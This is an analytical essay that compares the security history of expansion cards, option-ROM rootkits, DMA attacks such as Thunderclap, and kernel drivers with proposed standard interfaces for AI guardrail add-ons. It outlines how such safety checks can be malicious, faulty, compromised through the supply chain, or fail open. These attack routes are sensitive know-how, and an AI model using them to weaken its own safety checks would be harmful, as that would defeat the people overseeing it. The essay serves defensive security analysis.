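# Third-party expansion cards and drivers as a security precedent for standard interfaces to AI safety add-ons

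## The question and the terms it needs

An expansion card is a circuit board that plugs into a computer to add something, such as a display output or more memory. It fits into a slot on an expansion bus, a set of shared wires that carries data between the cards, the processor and main memory. The rules for an open bus are public, so any firm can make a card that fits. Open buses did a lot to build the personal computer industry, but over the following decades they also let attackers get into computers through the cards and the software that came with them.

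Something similar is now developing around AI systems. Outside suppliers offer safety add-ons, components that check, filter, block or record what an AI system receives or does. Each add-on attaches to a host, the computer or AI system it connects to, through whatever connection that host offers. Draft standards would instead give add-ons a standard interface, a published set of rules that lets any supplier's component attach to any compliant host. One draft would add such checks, called "interceptors", to the Model Context Protocol, an open protocol that connects AI applications to outside tools and data. Whether the history of expansion cards is a reason to worry about these standards depends on what went wrong with the cards.

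### Two open buses

IBM announced its Personal Computer in August 1981 with five expansion slots. Buyers needed them because a display adapter and a floppy disk controller took up two, and extra memory could fill the rest. According to OS/2 Museum's *The IBM PC, 41 Years Ago* (2021), IBM gave itself about a year to go from first drawings to finished product, so the engineers borrowed heavily from an earlier IBM machine, the System/23 Datamaster. The 62-pin expansion connector was so close to the Datamaster's that existing Datamaster cards needed few or no changes.

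The same hurry explains much of the openness. IBM had no time to produce its usual documentation, so it published the complete schematics it already had, along with a commented listing of the BIOS, the built-in software that starts the machine. A competent engineer could use these to work out how to build a card or a copy of the whole computer. Many did, and Computer History Museum's *The IBM PC* describes the resulting "clones" as often better than the original. When IBM later tried to move customers to a new, incompatible bus, the clone makers stayed with the old one and named it Industry Standard Architecture, or ISA. Nothing in this account suggests that anyone had deliberately decided how far to trust third-party cards.

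Intel designed PCI (Peripheral Component Interconnect) more deliberately. The first specification came out on 22 June 1992, and rules for the connector and cards followed in April 1993. Intel wanted more speed because graphical operating systems such as Windows and OS/2 had created a bottleneck between the processor and the display, as PCI-SIG's *PCI Local Bus Specification* (2004) explains. In 2004, any applicant from the microcomputer industry could join PCI-SIG, the industry body that maintains the standard, for $3,000 a year. Members could propose changes, take part in compliance workshops and obtain a vendor number for their products. Intel put the membership at more than 740 companies in April 2002.

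PCI also made cards configure themselves. At power-on, the computer reads a small set of registers on each card to learn who made it, what it is and how much address space it needs, so it relies on the card to identify itself. The 2004 specification groups the benefits of the bus under eight headings, including performance, low cost and ease of use, but none of the eight is security. The heading for data integrity lists parity, which catches accidental transmission errors and is not designed to detect a hostile card.

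### Drivers, the kernel and direct memory access

An operating system also needs a driver, which is software that lets it use the card. In the example in Microsoft's *What is a driver?*, an application needs to read data from a device. The application calls the operating system, which calls the driver, and the driver gets the data and returns it through the operating system to the application. The device's manufacturer usually writes the driver, but if the device follows a published hardware standard, Microsoft can write it and the manufacturer need not supply one. This exception matters for the AI case because it shows that a standard can reduce the amount of outside code on a machine as well as increase it.

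Many drivers run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, whose code can read and change everything on the machine. Ordinary applications run outside it, each in its own private memory, so a word processor can crash without crashing anything else. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* states that a driver running in the kernel is not isolated from other drivers or from the operating system. If a sound card's driver writes to the wrong address, it can corrupt their data, and if it crashes, the whole computer crashes. Some drivers can run outside the kernel, and where to run them is a recurring choice in the later history.

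The card itself may also be able to reach the same memory through direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write main memory without the processor handling each transfer. A network card can place an arriving message straight into memory while the processor does other work. On the 1981 PC, a controller chip on the main board managed these transfers, mostly for the floppy drive, and a card could not take control of the bus. OS/2 Museum traces that ability to a later model, the PC/AT. It became a selling point of PCI, whose specification offers suitably equipped cards "direct access to main memory". Protections such as the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of memory a device can reach, came later. So did attacks on the option ROM, start-up code on a card that the computer runs before the operating system loads.

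### Trust boundaries, attack surface and code signing

A trust boundary is the point where a system should check incoming data or requests because they come from a less trusted source. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives an example of programmers losing track of this boundary. A website receives a username and stores it in the visitor's session record before checking that the visitor has logged in. Code elsewhere in the site may then treat the stored name as already checked. A programmer writing a driver could make the same mistake by assuming that the card will only send sensible values.

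An attack surface is all the points where an attacker can try to affect a system or take data from it. This definition closely follows the *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. A laptop's attack surface includes its wireless connection, its USB sockets and the files its owner opens.

Simply counting the points would mislead, though. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, weight each one by a ratio:

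weight = damage potential ÷ effort

Damage potential is the harm an attacker could do by using that point. Effort is the work of getting the access rights needed to use it. The measurement consists of three separate totals: one for the functions through which data enters or leaves, one for the communication channels, and one for stored data that an outsider can influence. A function that runs with full control of the machine counts for more than one that runs with an ordinary user's rights, so one more driver in the kernel can add more to the measurement than several more applications outside it. A high score means that an attacker can probably exploit whatever flaws exist with less work and to greater effect, not that the system has many flaws.

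Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature to a piece of code. An operating system might check the signature on a graphics driver before loading it. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) explains that a valid signature establishes who controlled the code when it was signed and that nobody has changed it since. It does not guarantee that the driver was written carefully.

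### What a safety add-on does, and where

The industry usually calls an AI safety add-on a guardrail. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions guardrails check, lists a good range of these tools. NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit for programming a sequence of checks around each call to a model. LlamaFirewall combines several detectors, including one for jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to drop its rules) and one that scans code for security flaws. Presidio finds and redacts sensitive content in the data passing to and from tools.

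A single request illustrates their positions. Suppose a shop runs an AI agent that answers customers and can issue refunds. When a customer writes in, an input filter receives the message before the model does. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines input filtering as removing or modifying bad inputs before they reach the processing stage, so the filter may rewrite the message or reject it.

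The model then produces a tool call, a structured request to the payment system to issue a refund. A check on tool calls runs at this point, before the request has any real effect. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a safety layer that intercepts tool calls, file operations and system commands before they reach the machine. Text filters are poorly suited to checking these actions. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Its verdict on a command to delete everything on a disk depends on the surrounding words, not on the fact that the deletion is irreversible.

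After the payment system responds, the model writes a reply and an output filter checks it. In the design *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes, this is the last check before the user sees anything, and it can block a bad reply even after an attack has influenced the agent. An audit log records the message, the tool call and the reply without changing them. Windows has long had a counterpart in its filter drivers, some of which sit between the operating system and a device only to record requests or to verify that other drivers handle them properly.

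All of these add-ons need substantial access to do their work. The input filter reads whatever customers type, the check on tool calls can stop a payment, and the audit log keeps a copy of everything.

### The argument under test

The case for treating expansion cards as a warning goes like this:

1. Outside cards and drivers were a recurring route to compromise.
2. The open interface was a cause.
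3. A standard interface for AI safety add-ons would share the features that did the harm.
4. So it would widen the attack surface.

Published cases can settle premise 1. Premise 2 is harder to settle, because a computer with a closed bus would still need drivers, and the manufacturer's own employees would also write bugs. An argument that blames openness has to show that it made security worse than it would have been with a closed bus, perhaps by bringing in more suppliers than anyone could vet.

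Premise 3 depends on which features caused the damage. If it came from running outsiders' code in the kernel, an add-on that runs on a separate server and receives only messages may have little in common with a driver. If it came from hosts accepting whatever an outside component reported without checking it, the resemblance could be close. A filter also has to read the messages it screens, whereas a sound card can work without reading the owner's passwords, so some of the access that looks like a design mistake in the hardware case may be unavoidable for safety add-ons.

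Someone could also accept all four statements and still think the standard is worth having. A wider attack surface is a disadvantage, but the add-on presumably stops some attacks.

### Wider than what?

"Widen" implies a comparison, but the argument gives no baseline. For much the same reason, Howard, Pincus and Wing used a relative measure in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. They thought it more useful to ask whether one system is more exposed than a similar one than to give a system a security score of its own. Their results for Windows show how much the host matters. They scored several versions against 20 kinds of opportunity for attack, with and without Microsoft's web server switched on. Adding the web server to Windows NT 4.0, where it was an optional pack, raised the score dramatically, while switching it on in Windows Server 2003 made only a marginal difference.

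There are two sensible baselines for AI systems. One is a system with no add-ons. Compared with that, the conclusion is close to true by definition, since any add-on brings new code and at least one new channel. It would be just as true of an add-on attached without a standard, so we learn little about standards from it.

The other baseline is a system whose add-ons attach through many private interfaces, which is closer to current practice. *AgentTrust* notes that LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building AI applications, each have their own hook points where a developer can attach outside code, with no safety rules built in. A supplier that wants to serve both has to write a connector for each. A standard could replace many of these connectors with one that gets more scrutiny. It could also lead people to install more add-ons from suppliers they know less about, and a flaw in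 the common interface could affect every host that adopted it. Answering the question against this baseline requires evidence about how these effects compare.

### Four ways an add-on can do harm

An add-on may be malicious, meaning its maker intends the harm from the start. An example is a filter that secretly forwards customers' messages to its author. Openness matters most directly for malicious add-ons, because a dishonest supplier can use an interface that is open to any supplier, unless somebody controls admission.

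An add-on may also be faulty with no attacker involved, as when a buggy driver crashes the kernel. If a check breaks in an AI system, the host can either fail open, letting messages through unchecked, or fail closed, blocking them all. Some faults can leave a vulnerability that an attacker finds later.

In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker gets into the code, build system or update channel of an honest and reasonably competent supplier and reaches its customers from there. Signatures may not help, since the harmful version can arrive through the normal channel with a valid signature. Cooper and colleagues list both the theft of signing keys and the signing of malicious code among the threats to a signing system. Restricting an interface to a few approved suppliers does not remove this risk, and it may make each of them a more attractive target.

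The remaining possibility is that an attacker reuses a genuine but flawed component. The attacker can install an old driver with a known flaw, even if the machine's owner never bought the device it was written for. This doesn't require writing a malicious driver or breaking into the company that made the real one. The code is exactly what the manufacturer released, and its signature is authentic. Releasing a corrected version doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a host that checks only signatures will keep accepting the old version until someone revokes its signature or adds that version to a blocklist.

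## Expansion cards: start-up code and direct access to memory

A card's option ROM can compromise a computer before the operating system loads a driver, and the card can reach main memory through direct memory access (DMA) once the computer is in use. Manufacturers had practical reasons for allowing both, and they took years to restrict either by default.

### Why a computer runs code from a card

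A computer may need a storage card to read the disk that holds its operating system, and a graphics card to show anything before the operating system loads. The computer's own firmware, such as the BIOS, cannot include instructions for every possible card, so card makers put the instructions on the card, in an option ROM. *UEFI Validation Option ROM Validation Guidance* (Manan, Cox and Lin), a Microsoft guide for computer manufacturers, lists graphics cards, network adapters and some storage controllers as the devices that typically need one.

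*Implementing and Detecting a PCI Rootkit* (Heasman, 2006) describes how PCs of the time handled this code. The firmware scanned the bus at power-on, copied any option ROM it found into main memory and ran it on the main processor. A graphics card's code then took over the routine that puts text on the screen. The firmware checked for a short marker showing that a ROM was present, but on most machines it did not check who had written the code. The operating system had not loaded yet, so none of its protections applied.

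Compatibility with old cards made the problem worse. The BIOS Boot Specification, an industry document on how a PC chooses what to start from, gave newer cards a way to indicate that they could start the machine. Older cards lacked this feature, so the specification allowed their option ROMs to take control of the whole boot process.

### A rootkit on a graphics card

Heasman, a consultant at the British firm NGS Software, used this arrangement to hide rootkits, programs that keep an attacker in control of a machine without the owner noticing. He built several and tested them on a popular graphics card. When the computer started, the firmware ran the card's altered option ROM, whose code could take over the Windows kernel as Windows loaded.

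An attacker could do this without making a malicious card or opening the case. Some option ROMs were on chips that had to be removed and exposed to strong ultraviolet light before they could be rewritten. But by 2006 software could rewrite the more common kind in place, and manufacturers often supplied Windows tools for doing this. An attacker who had already broken into a PC over the network and gained full rights could therefore put code on its graphics card that reinstalling Windows would not remove. Heasman knew of no PCI card that required signed firmware updates. Some older cards had a switch that blocked rewriting, but newer ones seemed to lack it, perhaps because of the cost.

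Heasman presented the work at a Black Hat security conference in February 2007. According to Route Fifty's *Firmware could be new frontier in hiding malicious code* (2007), he told the audience that software security was improving while the underlying hardware was getting more complex, which gave attackers an opportunity.

Heasman did not expect ordinary criminals to adopt the technique, because they wanted to infect as many machines as possible and code written for one hardware configuration would fail on most others. It suited an attacker with a particular target. The rootkit ran on the main processor and in main memory, so existing tools could look for its changes to the kernel. An investigator could also compare the card's ROM with the manufacturer's original, although most of the manufacturers he checked linked only to their latest version.

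### Thunderstrike

Thunderbolt, Intel's system for connecting external devices, later made it possible to attach a device with an option ROM by plugging in a cable. It carries PCI Express, the faster successor to PCI, so a Thunderbolt accessory can have an option ROM just as an internal card can. *Thunderstrike* (Hudson, 2014), a conference talk given on 29 December 2014, demonstrated the consequences for Apple's MacBooks.

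Apple's update routine checked the signature on new firmware before installing it. However, a Mac also ran option ROMs from attached devices during an update, and Hudson found that this code could bypass the check. An attacker with physical access to a MacBook could then replace the code that starts the machine. The Mac did not check the firmware again at start-up, so the altered version had control from the first instruction. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the hard drive did not remove it.

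Hudson's demonstration version also replaced the key that the Mac used to check updates, which stopped Apple's software from removing it. It could have copied itself to other Thunderbolt devices, which would have kept working normally. Hudson's web page, also titled *Thunderstrike*, describes a second version from 2015 that needed no special hardware.

eWeek reported that Apple released a fix on 27 January 2015. Apple's advisory, reproduced in AusCERT's *ESB 2015.0200* (2015), explains that Macs would stop loading option ROMs during firmware updates. This kept outside code from running at the most sensitive moment, and was a simpler change than vetting the code. According to Paganini's *Thunderstrike hack* (2015), the weakness had been public since 2012, between two and three years before the fix. Hudson thought a patch of a few bytes could have closed it, so technical difficulty probably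 doesn't explain the delay. However, Hudson considered the wider problem of securing Apple's start-up process much harder.

The CIA seems to have used an attack similar to Thunderstrike. Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues report this in *Thunderclap*, their 2019 study of attacks by peripheral devices, citing press coverage of documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017. Heasman had predicted this kind of attacker.

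### Checking signatures on start-up code

The main response on PCs was Secure Boot, which arrived with Windows 8 in 2012, about six years after Heasman's paper. Secure Boot is part of UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface), the standard that replaced the BIOS. The firmware stores one list of trusted certificates and signatures and another of revoked ones, and it checks an option ROM against both before running it. With Secure Boot on, the firmware does not run any option ROMs in the old format, because that format does not support authentication.

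In practice, Manan and colleagues explain, some firmware ran every option ROM unchecked by default, because no signed ones had been available while engineers were developing Secure Boot. This included TianoCore, reference code from which manufacturers derive their own firmware. The default was still in place in August 2013. Unless its manufacturer had changed the setting, a computer with Secure Boot switched on could still run unsigned code from a card. The guide suggests that manufacturers test for this by emptying the list of trusted certificates and starting the machine with a graphics card installed. If a picture appears, the firmware isn't checking the card's code.

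Another weakness was that, from 2011, Microsoft used the same certificate to sign other companies' option ROMs and their boot loaders, the programs that start an operating system. A server owner who needed a network card's option ROM to run also had to trust every boot loader signed with that certificate. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes the two certificates issued in 2023 to replace it, one for boot loaders and other start-up applications and one for option ROMs. An owner can now trust option ROMs without also trusting other companies' boot loaders.

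The shared certificate expired on 27 June 2026, but this did not disable the code it had signed. *Signing with the new 2023 Microsoft UEFI certificates* (Pratishtha, 2025), addressed to companies that submit start-up code to Microsoft, says that old signatures remain valid on any device that still trusts the old certificate. Four days after the expiry, someone asked on an event page (Poulsen, 2026) about older Nvidia and AMD graphics cards, and a Microsoft employee replied that they would continue to work.

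Blocking flawed start-up code depends on revoking its signature. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) explains that the code must pass tests of quality, safety and compatibility before it is signed, and that the signature can be revoked if someone later finds a vulnerability or malware. But according to Microsoft, a computer that has not received the 2023 certificates can no longer receive new revocations. It still starts normally and installs ordinary Windows updates, so its owner has little reason to notice. If researchers discover a flaw in an old graphics card's option ROM next year, these computers may continue to accept that ROM.

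Microsoft has also tightened the conditions for new signatures. From October 2025, it required companies to submit option ROMs separately from other start-up code and to undergo a yearly security audit by an approved outside firm. Pratishtha notes that some computers built for higher security may not trust the option ROM certificate by default, so their owners have to choose to let a card's code run.

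### How devices came to reach all of memory

Signature checks do not restrict direct memory access (DMA). Designers allowed DMA for speed, and they could regard a card as part of the computer because it sat inside the case. Drivers developed around what Markettos and colleagues describe as "historic mutual trust, hardware convenience, and performance maximization". They cite research on input and output in which the danger was already a concern on machines of the 1960s. Even so, PCI Express has no built-in way to vet or block an unauthorised card, so a card can send and receive once somebody attaches it.

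FireWire, an early competitor to USB, gave devices plugged into an external socket the same direct access to memory. Apple and Sony were among its users. A FireWire device could address the computer's memory itself, whereas the computer's own hardware and software decide where in memory to put messages from a USB device. Researchers soon showed that a FireWire device, or another computer connected by the cable, could copy the contents of memory and search them for passwords and disk encryption keys. One of their talks, in 2004, was titled *0wn3d by an iPod*.

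Thunderbolt brought full PCI Express to external ports, and its third version used the USB-C socket through which many laptops also charge. A malicious Thunderbolt device disguised as a charger would look the same as an ordinary USB-C charger. People may borrow a charger from a stranger even if they would hesitate to let that stranger install a card in their laptop.

### What an IOMMU does

An IOMMU sits between devices and main memory and translates the addresses that devices use. Hardware designers first intended it for sharing one computer among several virtual machines, and operating systems later adopted it as protection against malicious devices. It handles memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. Suppose device *d* asks for address *a*. The IOMMU splits the address into a page number *p* and a position *o* within that page:

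a = 4,096 × p + o

It then looks up *p* in the table for that device, T_d. If the table has an entry that permits the request, the device reaches this location in real memory:

physical address = 4,096 × T_d(p) + o

If there is no such entry, the IOMMU blocks the request. Suppose a network card requests a write to address 8,200, which is position 8 on page 2. If the card's table maps page 2 to real page 500, the data goes to address 2,048,008. If a storage card uses the same address, the IOMMU translates it through that card's own table, so the request reaches a different page or is blocked.

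The operating system fills in these tables. To send a packet through a network card, it should add an entry for the page that holds the packet, let the card read the packet, and then remove the entry. But a page is the smallest unit the IOMMU can open, so the card can access anything else stored on that page. A network buffer in macOS takes up only 256 bytes, so sixteen fit on one page. The entry can also stay open too long, leaving the card with access to memory that the operating system may have reused for something else.

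Fixing either problem takes time, which can slow a fast device. A 40-gigabit network card can transfer up to 60 million packets per second. Removing each entry completely before moving on can cut throughput by up to 80 per cent under heavy loads, according to earlier research cited by Markettos and colleagues. They suggest that such slowdowns may be why Linux and FreeBSD did not turn the IOMMU on by default.

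Apple did so first, in macOS 10.8.2 in 2012, eight years after the iPod talk. This blocked many of the existing attacks, and people who built attack tools began to treat the problem as solved. One of them wrote in a presentation, "DMA does not work! what to do?"

### The Thunderclap study

The tools that the IOMMU blocked had requested access to memory without imitating a recognisable product. Markettos and colleagues tested a malicious device that also worked as a network card. They used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, to run a software model of a common Intel card. The operating system recognised the card, loaded its usual driver and gave it the memory access a genuine one would need. The fake card also produced plausible network traffic. The team designed versions to fit inside a docking station, a projector and a charger, but did not fully engineer them.

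The researchers tested nine laptops, desktops and servers, connecting the device through internal slots and Thunderbolt ports. Of the systems they surveyed, only macOS turned the IOMMU on by default. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.1 left it off despite holding a formal security certification. The researchers turned it on for Linux and FreeBSD before testing, so the results below reflect a safer setting than those systems' default.

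| System | Use of the IOMMU | What the device could reach | Response by early 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 7, 8.1, and 10 Home and Pro | None | All memory | Protection against Thunderbolt devices on new computers with Windows 10 version 1803 |
| Windows 10 Enterprise | Only for an optional security feature | Almost all memory outside a protected container | As above |
| macOS 10.10 to 10.13 | On by default, with one table for all devices | Network traffic, including decrypted VPN data; full control of the machine before version 10.12.4 | Version 10.12.4 blocked the route to full control |
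| FreeBSD (attack shown on TrueOS 10.3) | Optional, with a table for each device | Control of the kernel | Malicious devices considered outside the project's threat model |
| Linux (Ubuntu, Fedora and Red Hat) | Optional, with a table for each device | Kernel data and decrypted VPN traffic; all memory on machines with a certain PCI Express feature | Intel's changes turned the IOMMU on for Thunderbolt and the feature off |

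The Windows attacks were simple because the device could access almost any memory. On macOS the main problem was the shared table, which meant that memory opened to one device was open to all of them. The system also kept the network buffers open all the time, so a device on the Thunderbolt port could read VPN data passing through the Mac's built-in network socket. The same buffers contained information that the kernel used to decide which code to run next, and the researchers took control of the machine by changing it.

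FreeBSD's separate tables stopped a device that only requested memory. Once the device behaved like a working network card, however, the driver gave it access to buffers that mixed data with control information, much as on macOS. Linux kept the two on separate pages, which prevented this attack, although the researchers could not tell whether the separation was deliberate. But they found that a Linux network buffer might fill half a page and leave the other half to unrelated kernel data, exposing that data to the device. Linux also kept a page open until the device reported that it had finished, so a malicious device could control how long its access lasted.

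The most instructive failure on Linux involved an optional PCI Express feature that saves time by letting a device translate addresses itself. The device marks its requests as already translated, and the IOMMU lets them through. Linux turned this on for any device that reported supporting it, so a device could exempt itself from a check that otherwise worked. On a machine with the feature, the researchers' card went from reaching no memory to reaching all of it.

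Access controls on the Thunderbolt port did not solve the problem either. Macs accepted devices from a list of approved products, but a fake card could report the identity of an approved one. Windows asked the user for approval, but the prompt named the device without describing the access it would get. Both systems also approved only the Thunderbolt part that connects the cable, not the PCI Express card behind it. When the researchers swapped the card inside their docking station, the Mac accepted the new one without a prompt.

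### What the vendors changed

Markettos and colleagues began contacting vendors in 2016. Apple's fix scrambled the control information and moved part of it where devices could not reach it. The researchers would have preferred a complete separation, as on Linux, but guessed that Apple considered such a change to its networking code too invasive. The team's Thunderclap question-and-answer page, *Modern computers are vulnerable to malicious peripheral devices*, warned that a Thunderbolt device could still read all of a Mac's network traffic.

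In 2018, fourteen years after the iPod talk and six years after Apple's change, Microsoft accepted that its security work should cover these attacks and introduced Kernel DMA Protection in Windows 10 version 1803. The protection used the IOMMU only against Thunderbolt devices. Computers upgraded to this version got the protection only if the manufacturer supplied a firmware update, and outside companies had to change their drivers to support it. Microsoft also confirmed that buffers sharing pages with other data remained a concern.

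Intel contributed the changes for Thunderbolt to version 5.0 of the Linux kernel, released in 2019. The FreeBSD Project asked for a copy of the paper and was concerned about the attacks, but its policy for security fixes did not cover malicious devices. One large laptop manufacturer wanted to understand how to deal with the problem before adding Thunderbolt 3 to its laptops.

None of this was a complete defence. Markettos and colleagues recommended giving every device its own table, exposing only the data it needs and closing access fully before reusing the memory. They also concluded that no general-purpose solution could do all this without slowing the computer significantly. To see whether fixes for network cards would suit other hardware, they recorded which parts of memory several kinds of card used. Network cards repeatedly used small areas. Graphics cards used small blocks scattered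 across a much wider range, which would require far more table entries than an IOMMU can keep ready for quick use. Some researchers working on graphics cards and similar hardware had proposed removing the IOMMU.

### Drivers compared with system calls

Operating system developers already had long experience protecting the kernel from untrusted code. To open a file, an ordinary program makes a system call, a request for the kernel to do something on its behalf. The processor keeps the program out of the kernel's memory, but a strange request can still trigger a bug in the kernel, so developers have spent decades testing and hardening the code that handles these requests.

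*Thunderclap*'s central argument is that an IOMMU puts a device in much the same position as a program that makes system calls. The device can no longer access memory freely, but it still exchanges data with a driver inside the kernel, and that exchange is an attack surface as rich as system calls. The thousands of drivers, amounting to millions of lines of code, were badly prepared for such attacks because their developers had mostly assumed that the hardware was trustworthy. An attacker can also choose which driver to target, because the operating system selects a driver according to the identity that the device reports.

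Devices and drivers also share memory while both are using it, whereas a system call copies much of its data, so shared data can change after it has been checked. One proposal for speeding up protection would keep a pool of memory permanently open to the device. Markettos and colleagues point out that the device could then change a packet's source address after the firewall had approved it.

An AI safety add-on that only exchanges messages with its host looks more like a USB device than a PCI card. Thunderclap treats USB as a separate problem, with a less privileged kind of access. That access is still not safe, since other researchers had built USB devices that send malformed messages to trigger errors in the driver. A host could similarly mishandle an add-on's reply. The lesson about self-reported identity would apply even without shared memory, to any host that decides how far to trust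 an add-on based on the add-on's own description.

The study gives only limited support to the idea that openness caused the harm. Thunderbolt was Intel's proprietary system and Apple restricted which Thunderbolt devices could connect to a Mac, yet the attacks worked there too. Heasman's rootkits and the Thunderclap device both relied on access that the host granted to legitimate hardware. Openness may still have contributed, since a market with more manufacturers has more drivers and probably more weak ones, but the study did not measure this.

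Some of these attacks don't require anyone to plug in a strange device. Markettos and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers took over network cards and Wi-Fi chips by sending them specially made packets. A chip compromised this way can attack the computer's memory from inside, even if an honest manufacturer made it and the owner installed it years ago.

### Motherboards that reported protection too early

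An IOMMU protects memory only after software sets it up, and in the first moments after power-on the firmware must do this. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (17 December 2025) disclosed that the firmware on some motherboards indicated that DMA protection was active when it had not set up the IOMMU correctly. A malicious PCI Express device could therefore read or change memory before the operating system's defences loaded.

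Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of Riot Games, the company behind the online game *Valorant*, found the flaw. Sheep Esports explains that some players cheat with cards that read or change the game's memory directly, bypassing both the processor and Windows. Riot's anti-cheat program, Vanguard, runs in the kernel but starts after the firmware. Riot Games warned that a sophisticated cheating device needed only the brief window at start-up to insert code and hide it before Vanguard loaded. The operating system could not detect the problem by reading the firmware's status report, because the report itself was wrong.

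The flaw affected boards from ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI. The CERT Coordination Center notified all four on 14 August 2025, about four months before publication. It listed six other companies, including Intel and AMD, as unaffected and marked the status of fourteen more entries as unknown. Gigabyte rated the flaw medium severity, 6.8 out of 10, because an attacker needs physical access. The remedy was a firmware update, but ASUS also told its customers to change a setting to "Enable with Full Protection" after installing it.

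Most owners of a home computer would probably never hear of such an update. To make some of them install it, Riot began blocking certain players from the game until they had updated their firmware, as Sheep Esports reported. By April 2026, Riot was also using a support page to tell owners of MSI boards with AMD processors to change the IOMMU setting from "Disabled" or "Auto" to "Enabled". Some players still had to turn on the underlying hardware by hand eight years after Microsoft introduced its protection for Windows.

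## Third-party drivers in the Windows and Linux kernels

An IOMMU does not restrict a card's driver, which runs on the main processor, often inside the kernel. Researchers have measured how common faults are in drivers, mostly on Linux, where the source code is public. On Windows, Microsoft has spent about two decades trying to control which drivers the kernel loads.

### How one driver can stop the whole computer

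A driver interacts constantly with the rest of the kernel. In *Improving the Reliability of Commodity Operating Systems*, Swift, Bershad and Levy counted more than 700 functions that the Linux kernel of the early 2000s offered to drivers and other add-on components, and more than 650 through which the kernel could call them. Drivers also accessed many of the kernel's data structures directly, with no function in between to check the access.

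A sound driver might keep using a block of memory after freeing it. If the kernel has since given that block to the file system, the driver's next write damages the file system's records. The crash may come minutes later, in file system code that has no bugs.

The operating system cannot easily determine how far such damage has spread, and continuing to run might corrupt the owner's data, so Windows halts the computer when it detects a fault in the kernel. In some cases, Linux instead ended the program that had called the driver and kept running, but it crashed if the fault occurred while the driver was responding to a signal from the device.

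An attacker who exploits a flaw in a kernel driver gets the same access as the driver, even if the driver only needed to burn discs or play sound.

### Error rates in Linux drivers

In *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (2001), Chou, Yang and colleagues tested whether drivers were more error-prone than the rest of the kernel. They ran 12 automatic checkers over 21 versions of Linux released over seven years. Each checker looked for violations of one rule, such as "do not use freed memory". The checkers found 1,025 errors in total.

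Most of the errors were in drivers, but so was about 70 per cent of the code. The researchers therefore counted the places where a programmer could have broken each rule and calculated a rate:

error rate = errors ÷ opportunities for that error

They then divided the error rate in drivers by the error rate in the rest of the kernel, so a result of 1 would mean the rates were equal. The result was almost 3 for four of the checkers and almost 7 for another, which looked for mistakes with locks (a lock stops two parts of the kernel from changing the same data at once).

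Later writers often repeated the higher number. Swift and colleagues, for instance, wrote that coding errors were seven times as frequent in Linux drivers, without adding that this was the most extreme result and came from the lock checker, which had found only 26 errors in the whole kernel. It would be fairer to say that several kinds of error were about three times as frequent in drivers.

Chou and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. People who write drivers tend to know the device better than the operating system, so they misuse kernel functions. And few people own any particular device, so its driver gets less testing than the core of the kernel, which everyone runs. Both reasons could apply to an AI safety add-on whose supplier knows a lot about filtering and little about the host.

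One rule accounted for 293 of the errors. It forbids a driver that holds a certain kind of lock, or has switched off signals from devices, from calling any function that might have to wait. Many developers seemed not to know about this rule. Publishing an interface does little for safety if its users don't know the rules that come with it.

The study's checkers found fairly simple mistakes in the source code, and the researchers counted trivial and serious errors equally. They did not try to establish how many of the errors an attacker could have used.

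### How the difference disappeared

In *Faults in Linux 2.6*, Palix, Thomas and colleagues (2014) repeated Chou and colleagues' study on every main version of Linux released between December 2003 and July 2011. The original checkers were not available, so they wrote their own and tried them first on the last version in the earlier study. There they found 569 faults, compared with the original 1,025, but in roughly the same parts of the kernel.

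Over the period studied, the kernel's code grew by 160 per cent but the number of faults grew by only 12.5 per cent. The number of faults per line therefore fell to 43 per cent of its original level. Drivers still contained the most faults because they made up over half the code, but from version 2.6.19 onwards their fault rate was no higher than the kernel's average. For most of the period, the code that adapts Linux to different processors had the highest fault rate.

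Palix and colleagues credit other developers' review of drivers, and they think the 2001 study helped direct attention to driver code. The fault rate of immature drivers supports this explanation. From version 2.6.28, Linux kept drivers that did not yet meet the usual standard in a separate directory, which standard distributions left out. That directory had a higher fault rate than even the processor code, while the main driver directory was about average. Review may not be the only reason, since the accepted drivers probably also had more users to report problems.

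Linux accepted drivers from many contributors throughout the study period, so accepting outside code doesn't have to mean accepting worse code. However, all the code in the study was in the public source tree, where the kernel's maintainers could read, correct or refuse it. A company that supplies a compiled program without its source code doesn't give the host's developers that chance.

Even with this scrutiny, the average fault lasted between two and a half and three years. At least one fault of a type the study covered had let an attacker take full control of a machine.

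### Nooks: isolating a faulty driver

The best-known figure for Windows comes from Swift and colleagues, who wrote that drivers caused 85 per cent of recently reported failures in Windows XP. They cite a 2003 source, Short, for this figure and did not measure it themselves. Because it is a share of failures, it does not show how many drivers had security flaws. They also cite Short for the finding that Windows XP desktops used more than 35,000 different drivers, in over 120,000 versions. An operating system's maker could not identify every add-on component in use, let alone test all the combinations.

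The Nooks system was designed to let Linux survive driver faults without requiring anyone to rewrite the drivers. It left each driver inside the kernel but allowed it to write only to its own part of memory. When a driver needed to change one of the kernel's records, Nooks gave it a copy and transferred the changes back afterwards. Nooks also checked requests between the driver and the kernel where it could. If a driver failed, Nooks unloaded it, released the resources it had been using and restarted it.

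The researchers tested Nooks by inserting random errors into five components: a sound driver, two network drivers, a file system and a web server that ran inside the kernel. They ran 400 trials on each component, with five errors per trial, and then repeated the same trials with Nooks switched on.

| Result over 2,000 trials | Without Nooks | With Nooks |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system crashed | 317 | 4 |
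| The component failed but the system kept running | 512 | 212 |

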